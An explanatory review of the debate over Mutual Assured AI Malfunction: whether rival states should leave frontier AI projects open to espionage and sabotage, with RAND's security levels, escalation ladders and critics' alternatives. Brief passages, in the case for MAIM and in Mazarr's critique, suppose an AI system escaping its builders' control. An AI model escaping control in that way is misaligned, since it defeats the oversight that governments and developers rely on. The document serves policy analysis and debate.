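# Objections to leaving frontier AI projects unhardened as a means of deterrence

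## What it means to leave an AI project unhardened

Leaving frontier AI projects unhardened is a proposed way for great powers to deter one another. A frontier AI project is a company or state effort to train the most capable AI systems, including its staff, code, chips and data centres. Hardening a project makes it more difficult to spy on, steal from, sabotage or destroy. A project is exposed if nobody has hardened it against a rival great power, whether through neglect or by choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals should largely refrain from hardening their projects against one another, because a state that expects sabotage will not dare to race for dominance. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety,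 a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

### What a rival could copy or disable

The most valuable thing a thief can take from an AI project is its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. In a training run, developers pass enormous amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips and adjust these numbers until the model performs well. According to a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, producing weights takes chips, data and research on a large scale, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report explains that using a stolen copy takes only the computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the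 weights. The developer can then neither restrict nor monitor what the thief does with the model.

Research ideas are also worth copying. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such ideas halved, roughly every eight months, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A thief can't run a stolen idea and has to use it in training their own models. It is therefore worth most to a rival that already has chips, data and engineers, and that rival can use it to improve one model after another. Ideas are also easier to steal or leak than weights, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an important idea may fit into a short conversation.

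Unlike theft, sabotage and destruction stop the owner's project from running, and they have different targets. Hendrycks and colleagues include the training run itself, which a saboteur could quietly spoil; the chips and the factories that make them; and a data centre's power, cooling and buildings. They call any act that disrupts a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and they arrange hostile acts on an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to missile strikes and wider hostilities.

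Stealing weights is also on that ladder, beside covert sabotage, even though it breaks nothing. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gave a reason in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, two policy analysts who doubt the MAIM argument. He argued that the gap between a state's own AI and its rival's is what threatens the state, and that stealing the rival's weights narrows the gap.

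### Five kinds of hardening

Security against theft stops outsiders and staff from copying weights and ideas. RAND describes one such measure, a software interface that lets researchers work with a model but gives them little chance to copy its weights.

Physical protection keeps buildings and machines working under attack, and the standard example is a data centre deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is nearly hopeless for a frontier project. They estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering problem, and refitting the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

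A state can also conceal its work, either by using secret sites or by hiding its progress at known ones. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could deliberately make it hard for an enemy to tell how far its AI has come, and so where and when to strike. Another method is dispersal with backups, in which the developer spreads training over many places and keeps spare copies so that it can carry on after losing a data centre.

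In the remaining kind of hardening, a state leaves the project unchanged but announces that it will answer any maiming attack with retaliation so severe that no rival will try one. Wildeford and Delaney cite as a precedent the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Khoja calls such a threat "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

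These measures protect against different hostile acts, so a project can be hardened against some and still be exposed to others. A buried supercomputer may survive a missile but, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, remain vulnerable to hackers or a disloyal employee. A threat of massive retaliation does little to deter a thief whom nobody can identify. Protection can also vary within a single kind of hardening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that might reasonably guard its weights against the routine operations of foreign intelligence agencies but its research ideas only against opportunistic hackers, if it judged the weights more likely to be targeted.

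Some kinds of hardening conflict with each other. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and it lists less secure extra copies among the ways thieves get in. Dispersing a project so that it can survive a missile strike requires more sites and more spare copies, which gives thieves more places to look.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are a common scale for protection against theft. Each level is defined by the class of attacker it should stop. The five attacker classes are based on what RAND calls operational capacity, which is the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes when they extended the scheme from theft of model weights to theft of ideas.

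| Level | Attack it should stop | Resources behind one operation, at most | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and expertise but real access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
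| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state access that took decades to build | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

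The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything that SL1 to SL3 require. No level guarantees security. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the relevant attacks, and SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND listed protective measures for each level after interviewing about thirty experts, who largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation of the highest class. The attacker definitions are therefore more reliable than any claim that a given set of measures meets SL4 or SL5.

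SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much the attacking state cares about the target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations. A government that believed a rival's AI project threatened its survival would presumably use one of that handful against it.

The important boundary for the argument about exposure is between SL3 and SL4, which separates criminals, terrorists and insiders from states. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure their information against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideologically motivated insiders, but they reject trying to keep out the most capable states as implausible and self-defeating. Their position corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The fit is imperfect because SL4 also covers the intelligence agencies of many countries besides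 the great powers, and a project that stops at SL3 is open to those as well.

The scale is also limited to the theft of weights. RAND excluded attacks meant to corrupt a model or put it out of service, so a developer could meet every SL5 requirement in a surface building that one missile would destroy.

### Exposure as fact and exposure as policy

A project may be exposed simply because its owners have not protected it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe this kind of exposure in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They write that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that security at most laboratories is lax. These claims describe present conditions, which enough money and engineering could change.

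A policy of exposure means deliberately leaving a project open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "formal understandings" between states not to fortify large data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for somewhat less. They want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney gives the bluntest version in his review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). He advises readers who prefer MAIM to an American race, "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5," though he does not himself insist on that preference.

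A state might adopt such a policy alone or by agreement. It might also have little choice, because a rival could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre the state tried to build, as Khoja notes in his comment.

The early debate tended to confuse fact with policy. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the MAIM paper was a forecast or a recommendation, and Khoja conceded that it could have been clearer. The distinction affects what counts as evidence, since a string of break-ins at AI companies would show that the companies are exposed but would not be a reason to keep them exposed. The policy makes little difference while hardening is too slow and expensive to attempt. It begins to have a downside when a developer could protect itself and its government asks it not to.

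### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial leads people to expect that the act will fail, as when a cyclist buys a lock too strong for a thief to cut. Deterrence by punishment leads them to expect a penalty that outweighs the gain, as when a city catches and jails bicycle thieves, even though a thief may well get the bicycle. Security against theft, physical protection, concealment and dispersal all work by denial, while Khoja's "effective hardening" works by punishment.

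MAIM is mainly a threat of denial. A state racing for superintelligence expects a rival to disable its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this is pre-emption, not retaliation, and that it can deter even if the victim never learns who did the damage. Rivals threaten punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where they target things unrelated to AI.

Both sides can use denial, since a state can sabotage a racing rival's project and the rival can harden that project so that sabotage fails. A government that leaves its project unhardened gives up much of its own protection to keep the rival's threat of sabotage believable, and it counts on the rival to do the same. Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each can disable the other's project and both know it.

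The objections to choosing it are these:

- A project that a great power can enter may be open to third parties as well, among them criminals, terrorists, smaller states and insiders, who have no stake in the standoff.
- The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone from racing, a problem that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approaches by asking what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.
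- Governments may refuse to leave a vital asset open to an adversary, and Delaney adds that giving way to threats of sabotage may look weak.
- Mutual vulnerability may reward a breakout, in which one state protects its project before its rival can respond.
- The obvious compromise, in which developers guard the weights and leave the facilities open to attack, may fail because the measures that keep thieves from the weights also shut out the spies and saboteurs on whom the deterrent relies.

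## The case for keeping AI projects mutually vulnerable

These objections all answer a four-step argument. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals can sabotage its project before that happens, and they have good reason to. A state that expects sabotage will hold back from racing. Governments should therefore preserve the conditions that make sabotage possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the argument in March, and Hendrycks and Khoja defended it against critics that September.

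### Why a rival's lead is frightening

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and they think this speed would matter more than any one invention. Unlike most military disadvantages, this is one other countries might not survive, because it could undermine nuclear deterrence. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave two examples: AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, and a breakthrough in missile defence. Either would endanger a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

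The leading state could promise to use its AI only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia. Even if the promise were sincere, the state might lose control of the AI it had built. Both rivals and allies therefore have reason to fear the project, whether it succeeds or goes wrong.

All this assumes that the lead would be large. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it, because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, could turn a short lead into an enormous one. In the interview, Hendrycks gave the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly acquires 100,000 artificial ones, each working a hundred times faster than a person. If research ran ten times faster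 than it does today, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

That is why the proponents treat a recursion as the clearest case for sabotage. They concede that a recursion may not work as quickly as its advocates hope, but most frontier AI companies plan to attempt one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

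### Why the threat of sabotage would restrain a race

Proponents think the means of sabotage already exist because frontier projects are large, visible and poorly guarded. Hendrycks told Frazier that American AI development is "basically an open book" to China. Proponents also think governments would need little persuading to sabotage a rival's project. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low, and military cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt it.

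Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that threatening to sabotage another country's AI would be "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance fits that description better than the response does. They regard sabotage as self-defence when a rival is seeking complete power. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect opinion to change as the military implications of superintelligence become clear.

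If a government believes all this about its rivals, racing to build superintelligence looks like a poor use of resources. Hendrycks and colleagues think this expectation could hold states back without long treaty negotiations, as long as each side understands its position. A state that raced anyway would have to move money and engineers from research to protection, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that watching this shift would tell rivals a lot about the state's intentions.

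Their strongest argument is that the dangers critics see in MAIM would exist without it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a state might attack too early on bad intelligence, or that a sudden breakthrough might cause panic, but they say any race to superintelligence carries these risks. Without MAIM, states would still be afraid and would still prepare to attack, but they would have no shared understanding of which acts would provoke which response. On this view, hardening a project would leave rivals afraid while removing their less violent options. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

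This reply is persuasive if rivals would go to war over a protected project. If they would object but accept it, hardening would be the safer choice, and the case for leaving projects exposed would be much weaker.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder, an ordering of hostile acts, so that each side can tell how serious an attack is meant to be. Their ladder has five main rungs.

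| Rung | What the attacking state does | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the rival's project has come and where it is weak | The project continues, and its owner may notice nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils training or the supply of chips | The owner loses time and may blame ordinary technical faults |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data centre or the power and cooling it needs | Work stops for a while, and the owner knows why |
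| Physical attack | Destroys facilities by force | The owner loses equipment and perhaps lives, and war becomes much more likely |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | The dispute spreads beyond the project |

A state can use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder as warnings. If a rival ignores its objections, a limited act of sabotage shows that they are serious while leaving time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja think such acts could even establish red lines that diplomats had failed to agree on. For this to work, both governments must already know the ladder. Otherwise, the victim of a cyberattack on a data centre might mistake it for the start of a general war.

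The authors don't expect states to escalate very far. They describe physical attacks on data centres as probably unnecessary, and they deny advocating attacks at all. They want each side to believe that the other could attack.

Delaney describes a longer and more severe escalation ladder for a case in which China tries to stop an American project. It includes assassinating leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks China would be far less willing to take these steps than to launch cyberattacks. He also notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognise in flight as non-nuclear, so a conventional missile attack meant to destroy a few buildings might look like the start of a nuclear war.

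Cyber operations are much less severe than the next steps up the escalation ladder, and much of the case for exposure rests on that difference. A developer that closed its networks to a determined rival would remove the options that kill nobody, leaving the rival to either give up or do something far more dangerous.

### How much security the proponents want

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines three approaches: deterrence, economic and military competitiveness, and non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other reckless groups. It therefore does not call for leaving laboratories open to everyone. In the interview, Hendrycks said that such groups lack the prudence or instinct for self-preservation that restrains a superpower. Threatening their AI projects would not deter them, so the only remedy is to keep them from getting the technology. He wants governments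 to know where advanced chips are and stop these groups from buying them, and he thinks the United States and China could cooperate on this.

The same reasoning explains why Hendrycks and colleagues would guard information against terrorists and insiders but not against a great power. They distinguish three levels of protection and recommend the middle one, which stops short of "superpower-proof" security. When Frazier took Hendrycks to be asking for better protection against China, Hendrycks replied that he was not urging companies to become state-proof.

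Hendrycks's reasons were mostly practical. He expected securing the companies to be very difficult and take many years, partly because a foreign intelligence service could bypass a company's defences by spying on its leaders' personal devices. He also said that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies, and that a foreign state could put them under pressure. A company that was serious about keeping China out might have to dismiss them, require security clearances for everyone else and move the work to isolated sites. He thought the companies would then lose much of their workforce and the United States would lose its competitiveness.

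These are good reasons for a company not to attempt the highest level of security this year. They are weaker reasons for a lasting policy, because a government that thought its survival was at stake could decide to accept the drawbacks. They also apply unevenly, since a Chinese developer with a mostly Chinese staff would presumably lose fewer people by excluding foreigners than an American one.

Hendrycks also thought that shutting a superpower out would make the standoff less stable, a reason that would still hold if good security became cheap. A government that cannot see inside a rival's project cannot check whether its fears are justified, so it may assume the worst, and it has fewer mild ways to respond. Hendrycks compared keeping projects visible to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another inspect their territory from the air. The policy of exposure depends much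 more on this argument about stability than on the practical reasons.

### Measures to make exposure safer

Leaving AI projects open to sabotage would be reckless if every attack risked killing many people, so proponents combine it with other measures. One is an understanding not to fortify large data centres. Another is to build them in remote locations, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend based on the nuclear-era idea that each side should aim at the other's military bases and spare its cities. Hendrycks also observed that an attack on a data centre's power plant would cause much more anger if the plant also served a city.

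Proponents also want states to become better at spying on rival AI projects and disrupting them through cyberattacks. This follows from the escalation ladder, because a government that can see a rival's progress clearly and halt it with a cyberattack has less need of missiles.

Inspection would help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. A large data centre might be running a recursion or serving ordinary chatbot users, and a rival that could not tell which might attack it in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand access. They hope that AI systems could eventually do some of the inspecting, by examining a site's code and reporting only whether the owner was breaking the rules, without giving away any secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention ways to verify where chips are.

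Proponents see the threat of sabotage as a route to agreement. Wary governments won't accept a promise to halt development unless they can detect cheating and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, which deterrence would give them. Espionage and sabotage would enforce restraint at first, and inspections would later take over some of the enforcement.

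Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. The original paper ends with several countries jointly supervising a slow intelligence recursion, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. Keeping projects vulnerable is meant to delay superintelligence until states can build it on terms their rivals accept.

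### The forecast and the recommendation

Khoja separated two claims in his reply to Wildeford and Delaney. The descriptive claim is that great powers can already watch and cripple one another's AI projects, and that they will have a motive to do so if one of them gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. He called the facts behind this, above all the concentration of computing power, "fortunate".

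The normative claim is that states should keep their projects vulnerable even as those facts change. Khoja wrote that they could change if developers learned to train powerful systems with less computing power or spread the work over more sites, or if governments took over security and made projects much harder to monitor or steal from. He suggested that states could preserve the balance by agreeing to keep their computing power concentrated even when they no longer had to, to disclose how much they have and what they are doing with it, and to refrain from some kinds of hardening.

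The fact that AI projects are vulnerable today is not a reason to keep them that way, so proponents have to show governments that the world would be more dangerous if the projects were protected. The Center for AI Safety, one of the proponents, runs a campaign website urging policymakers to put the strategy into action.

Delaney has tried to put a number on the forecast. He breaks it into three premises, using China as the state that feels threatened:

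- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70%.
- If China expects that, it will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. The figure depends on Delaney's personal judgements, and he treats the premises as largely independent, although he accepts that they influence one another. China would be less likely to attack, for example, if it expected the United States to hit back hard. Even so, the exercise shows that because all three premises must hold, someone could find each more likely than not and still think the forecast would probably fail.

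### Delaney's advice against the highest security level

Delaney does not claim to settle the separate question of whether states should want such a standoff, but he compares three outcomes. In the first, the threats escalate into nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the third, China never attacks, and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

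A simplified version of the comparison fits in one line. The standoff is the better choice if

(1 − p) × S × V > R,

where p is the chance that it ends in nuclear war, S is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, and R is the chance of solving it in a race. V is the value of a future shared with China, measured against a value of 1 for a future led by the United States. Nuclear war and failed alignment both count as zero.

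Suppose the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 75%, and a shared future is as good as an American one. The standoff is then worth having if the risk of nuclear war is below one in three. But if a shared future is worth only two-thirds as much, no risk of war is acceptable, because the two options are equally good even at zero risk. People who agree on every technical question could therefore disagree about the policy.

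Hendrycks and Khoja would object to the right-hand side, which assumes that a race would not lead to war. They think a race between heavily protected projects would itself invite panic and attack. If they are correct, the comparison must include a risk of war on both sides, and it depends on whether keeping projects exposed raises or lowers that risk.

For readers who conclude that the standoff is preferable to an American race, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places and making China more aware of the dangers of a race. He also suggests preparing war plans for several versions of the conflict, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival. He advises against pursuing SL5, the top of RAND's scale, because without that protection rival states could see more of what a project was doing and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would be less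 likely to turn to missiles.

Delaney's advice is the most explicit statement of the policy, and it is more cautious than the middle standard that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Their standard stops at roughly SL3, but a developer following Delaney's advice could still reach SL4, which keeps out the routine operations of foreign intelligence services. A great power could then get in only through one of its few top-priority operations.

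Delaney's version therefore exposes a project to far fewer attackers, but rivals might not get the steady view of the project that is supposed to keep them calm. A government that can look inside only through a rare and costly operation may have to decide whether to attack using old information.

### The argument since September 2025

It is unclear whether any proponent has changed position since Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply. The reply kept all the main claims of the original paper but put more weight on communication and verification. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still cited the original paper and its critics from the 2025 exchange.

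In a 2026 talk, transcribed in the meaninginhistory blog post *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Schmidt said that the latest analysis put China within six months of the United States in AI. A year earlier, he had thought the gap was one to two years. A narrower gap supports what Hendrycks told Frazier in 2025, that the United States could not count on winning by racing ahead. But it also weakens the motive for sabotage. Khoja accepted that states would have less reason to attack one another's projects if they were confident that the gap would stay small. The case for mutual vulnerability then depends even more on the claim that a recursion could suddenly widen the gap.

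Support for sabotaging a rival's AI also comes from outside the group that proposed MAIM. Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, wrote a report on what the United States should do if China developed artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human reasoning, first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (September 2026), Stokes wants the government to be ready to sabotage China's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists bombing as the last and most dangerous option.

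That is close to the ladder in the 2025 paper, and is some evidence that people trained in national security find the logic of sabotage natural. It offers less support for leaving one's own projects exposed, because the United States could follow all of Stokes's advice about China's data centres while doing everything possible to protect its own.

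## What the critics would do instead

Critics who reject mutual vulnerability disagree about what governments should do about the race. Some would protect American projects and threaten anyone who attacked them. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, would keep the threat of sabotage but apply it much earlier, before anyone has built the most dangerous systems. Several researchers at RAND would abandon the threat of sabotage and make countries better able to withstand attacks and surprises.

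### Harden the projects and deter attacks

Wildeford and Delaney briefly outline an option in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide its progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack.

The alternative is attractive because the United States could still win. A working MAIM standoff would preserve today's balance of power, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that this could mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They call the alternative risky and do not endorse it, but they say it isn't obviously riskier than a standoff in which the two governments have never agreed on red lines or an escalation ladder.

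Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much longer case for protection in June 2024, nine months before the MAIM paper. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that he most feared China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as the United States was about to start what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. China would then start its own, the American lead would disappear, and both countries would rush ahead without safety precautions.

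He thought research ideas needed protection even sooner than weights, because American labs were already working out the methods that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require. He guessed that keeping those methods secret could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

Aschenbrenner's proposed measures went far beyond what any company had in place. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be as well guarded as the most secure military bases, even if they only ran finished models. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, and nobody could run code without approval from several people. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would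 take something close to a government project.

The main drawback is slower research. Aschenbrenner argued that a company accepting a 10% slowdown alone might lose to its competitors, but if every American laboratory accepted it, the country would keep 90% of its research speed as an advantage over China. Instant theft would leave it with no advantage. He also expected the government to demand strict security eventually, and thought a sudden crackdown would slow research much more than gradual preparation.

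The 10% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, argues that state-proof security would slow research a lot, including safety research. That matters to Aschenbrenner's argument because he wanted a lead partly to buy time for safety work. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one or two months would leave none. Security measures that slowed safety research would use up some of that margin.

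Aschenbrenner and the MAIM proponents have a more basic disagreement than the one over security, which is whether a long American lead is safe. Aschenbrenner considered it the best protection against disaster, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it is what would most likely provoke a rival to attack. Aschenbrenner also warned that leaks would erase the lead. Schmidt's 2026 estimate that China is within six months of the United States does not show that he was right, because Chinese developers may have caught up through their own work.

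Others have since worked on how to carry out such a lockdown. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examined how the United States could set up and secure a national project, drawing on a year of research and more than 100 interviews, including some with former intelligence and special forces personnel. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of a smaller effort, a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, says the group wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. If the task force succeeds, that would remove much of the practical case for leaving projects exposed.

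The case for protection doesn't depend on superintelligence. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *America's Endangered AI*, Heiding and Inglis (2026) treat AI as the latest target in a long history of industrial theft. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft between 1995 and 2024. In one, the wind-turbine company Sinovel stole control software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Sinovel later sold turbines in the United States that contained the software. Heiding and Inglis stress that American defences failed every time, although a catalogue of known thefts would leave out most failed attempts.

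Heiding and Inglis want Congress to classify AI as critical infrastructure, so that the federal cybersecurity agency can set and enforce minimum standards. One binding set of rules would cover how frontier developers store weights, train models and control their staff's access. Chip makers would track where their most advanced products go, and developers would monitor what data leaves their data centres. Heiding and Inglis would also keep the teams that help hacked companies separate from law enforcement, as Singapore does, because companies that fear prosecution tend to hide break-ins.

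The deterrent in their plan is a public declaration that large-scale theft of AI secrets is a strategic attack. The government would respond to such theft with sanctions, tighter export controls and prosecutions, and if necessary by disrupting the attacker's infrastructure. This is much milder than the massive retaliation in Wildeford and Delaney's sketch, but it would still punish the theft of weights, which is one of MAIM's less violent options.

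All these plans could also make rivals more hostile. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner described more likely. A government that sees AI this way will take extraordinary measures to defend itself, and its rivals will have reason to do the same.

### Restrain development earlier

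Abecassis accepts the fear behind MAIM but objects to the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues set. He thinks that waiting for an intelligence recursion means waiting until the last possible moment. A state might need very little time to switch its AI systems from ordinary programming to AI research and then turn the results into a weapon.

Moving the line back slightly, to models that can automate research, creates other problems. A developer that trains a model to be the best at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even without intending to. Developers can't reliably predict how good a new model will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies.

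Abecassis would therefore set the line earlier, at physical inputs such as the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and large data centres are much easier to observe than the abilities of a model, and stopping work there would prevent advanced AI development altogether. He gives no threshold for either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a well-known earlier version of the idea in *TIME* in 2023. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Abecassis, whose essay begins with that proposal, would also explore combining threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

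If anything, restraining development early requires data centres to be vulnerable rather than protected, since nobody could enforce a limit on a facility that could survive any attack. Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets the usual conditions for deterrence, but his remedy still depends on states being able to stop one another. He objects mainly to how much development MAIM would allow before anyone acted.

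A theoretical model gives some support to acting early. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe prevents some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects its rival to notice. As AGI approaches, less time remains to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment becomes a weaker deterrent.

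Any such agreement would also be difficult in the same model, because a state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Both states have to make their industries transparent, so whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. These results follow from the model's assumptions about how states behave, and are not evidence that the United States and China would accept such an agreement.

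Abecassis acknowledges that the main drawback is having to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Chips and data centres that could support a recursion could also support medical research or ordinary business software, so limiting them would affect harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid most of that delay by allowing development to continue until it threatens the balance of power. Abecassis doubts that anyone can separate the benefits from the danger so neatly, because the same general improvements produce both.

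### Build stability without sabotage

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States try to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, however quickly it arrives, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast about the paper, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compared the transition to shooting the rapids. The government has little control over the speed of the technology and cannot see far ahead, so its first task is to keep the boat upright.

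The name comes from nuclear strategy. If enough of a country's weapons could survive an attack, its leaders did not have to respond at once. In Mueller's account, people in the 1950s feared that a surprise attack could disarm one of the superpowers. By the late 1960s, both had arsenals that could survive a first strike, and crises became less intense because their leaders had time to think.

Frelinger and Mueller want to gain time in a similar way. They would make the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. They also want the United States to develop countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons faster, so that a Chinese breakthrough would not force an immediate choice between surrender and war. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the paper, they propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center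 for AI. They would also harden and disperse AI infrastructure, add backups and protect key personnel.

The reviewer doubts the critics' claim that hardening and dispersal would be relatively cheap. These measures would take money and engineers, and could make computing less efficient during a close race. More fundamentally, the reviewer worries that if AI systems began improving themselves very quickly, a country that had survived the transition might only have postponed its defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja's case for sabotage starts from the same possibility.

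Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, answers that a sudden leap is unlikely and that he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, reaching some fields long before others. Even a brilliant AI scientist would need people to validate its discoveries and factories to make its products, so he thinks many of the advantages would take years to appear. On this view, no single moment would give one state absolute power over the rest. The more likely dangers are separate events, such as a terrorist making a pathogen or an AI system escaping control, and a country can't prevent most of those by bombing a rival's data centres.

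Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would write the promise into its doctrine and show restraint in how it used new AI capabilities. The two countries could also work together on threats that both fear, such as biological terrorism.
- The United States would collect as much intelligence as possible on AI programmes in China and elsewhere. It would also watch for misuse and loss of control.
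- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.
- It would make its AI industry and the wider society more resilient. For the AI industry, this means concealing, dispersing, defending and hardening facilities and adding spare capacity. For everyone else, it includes much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public.

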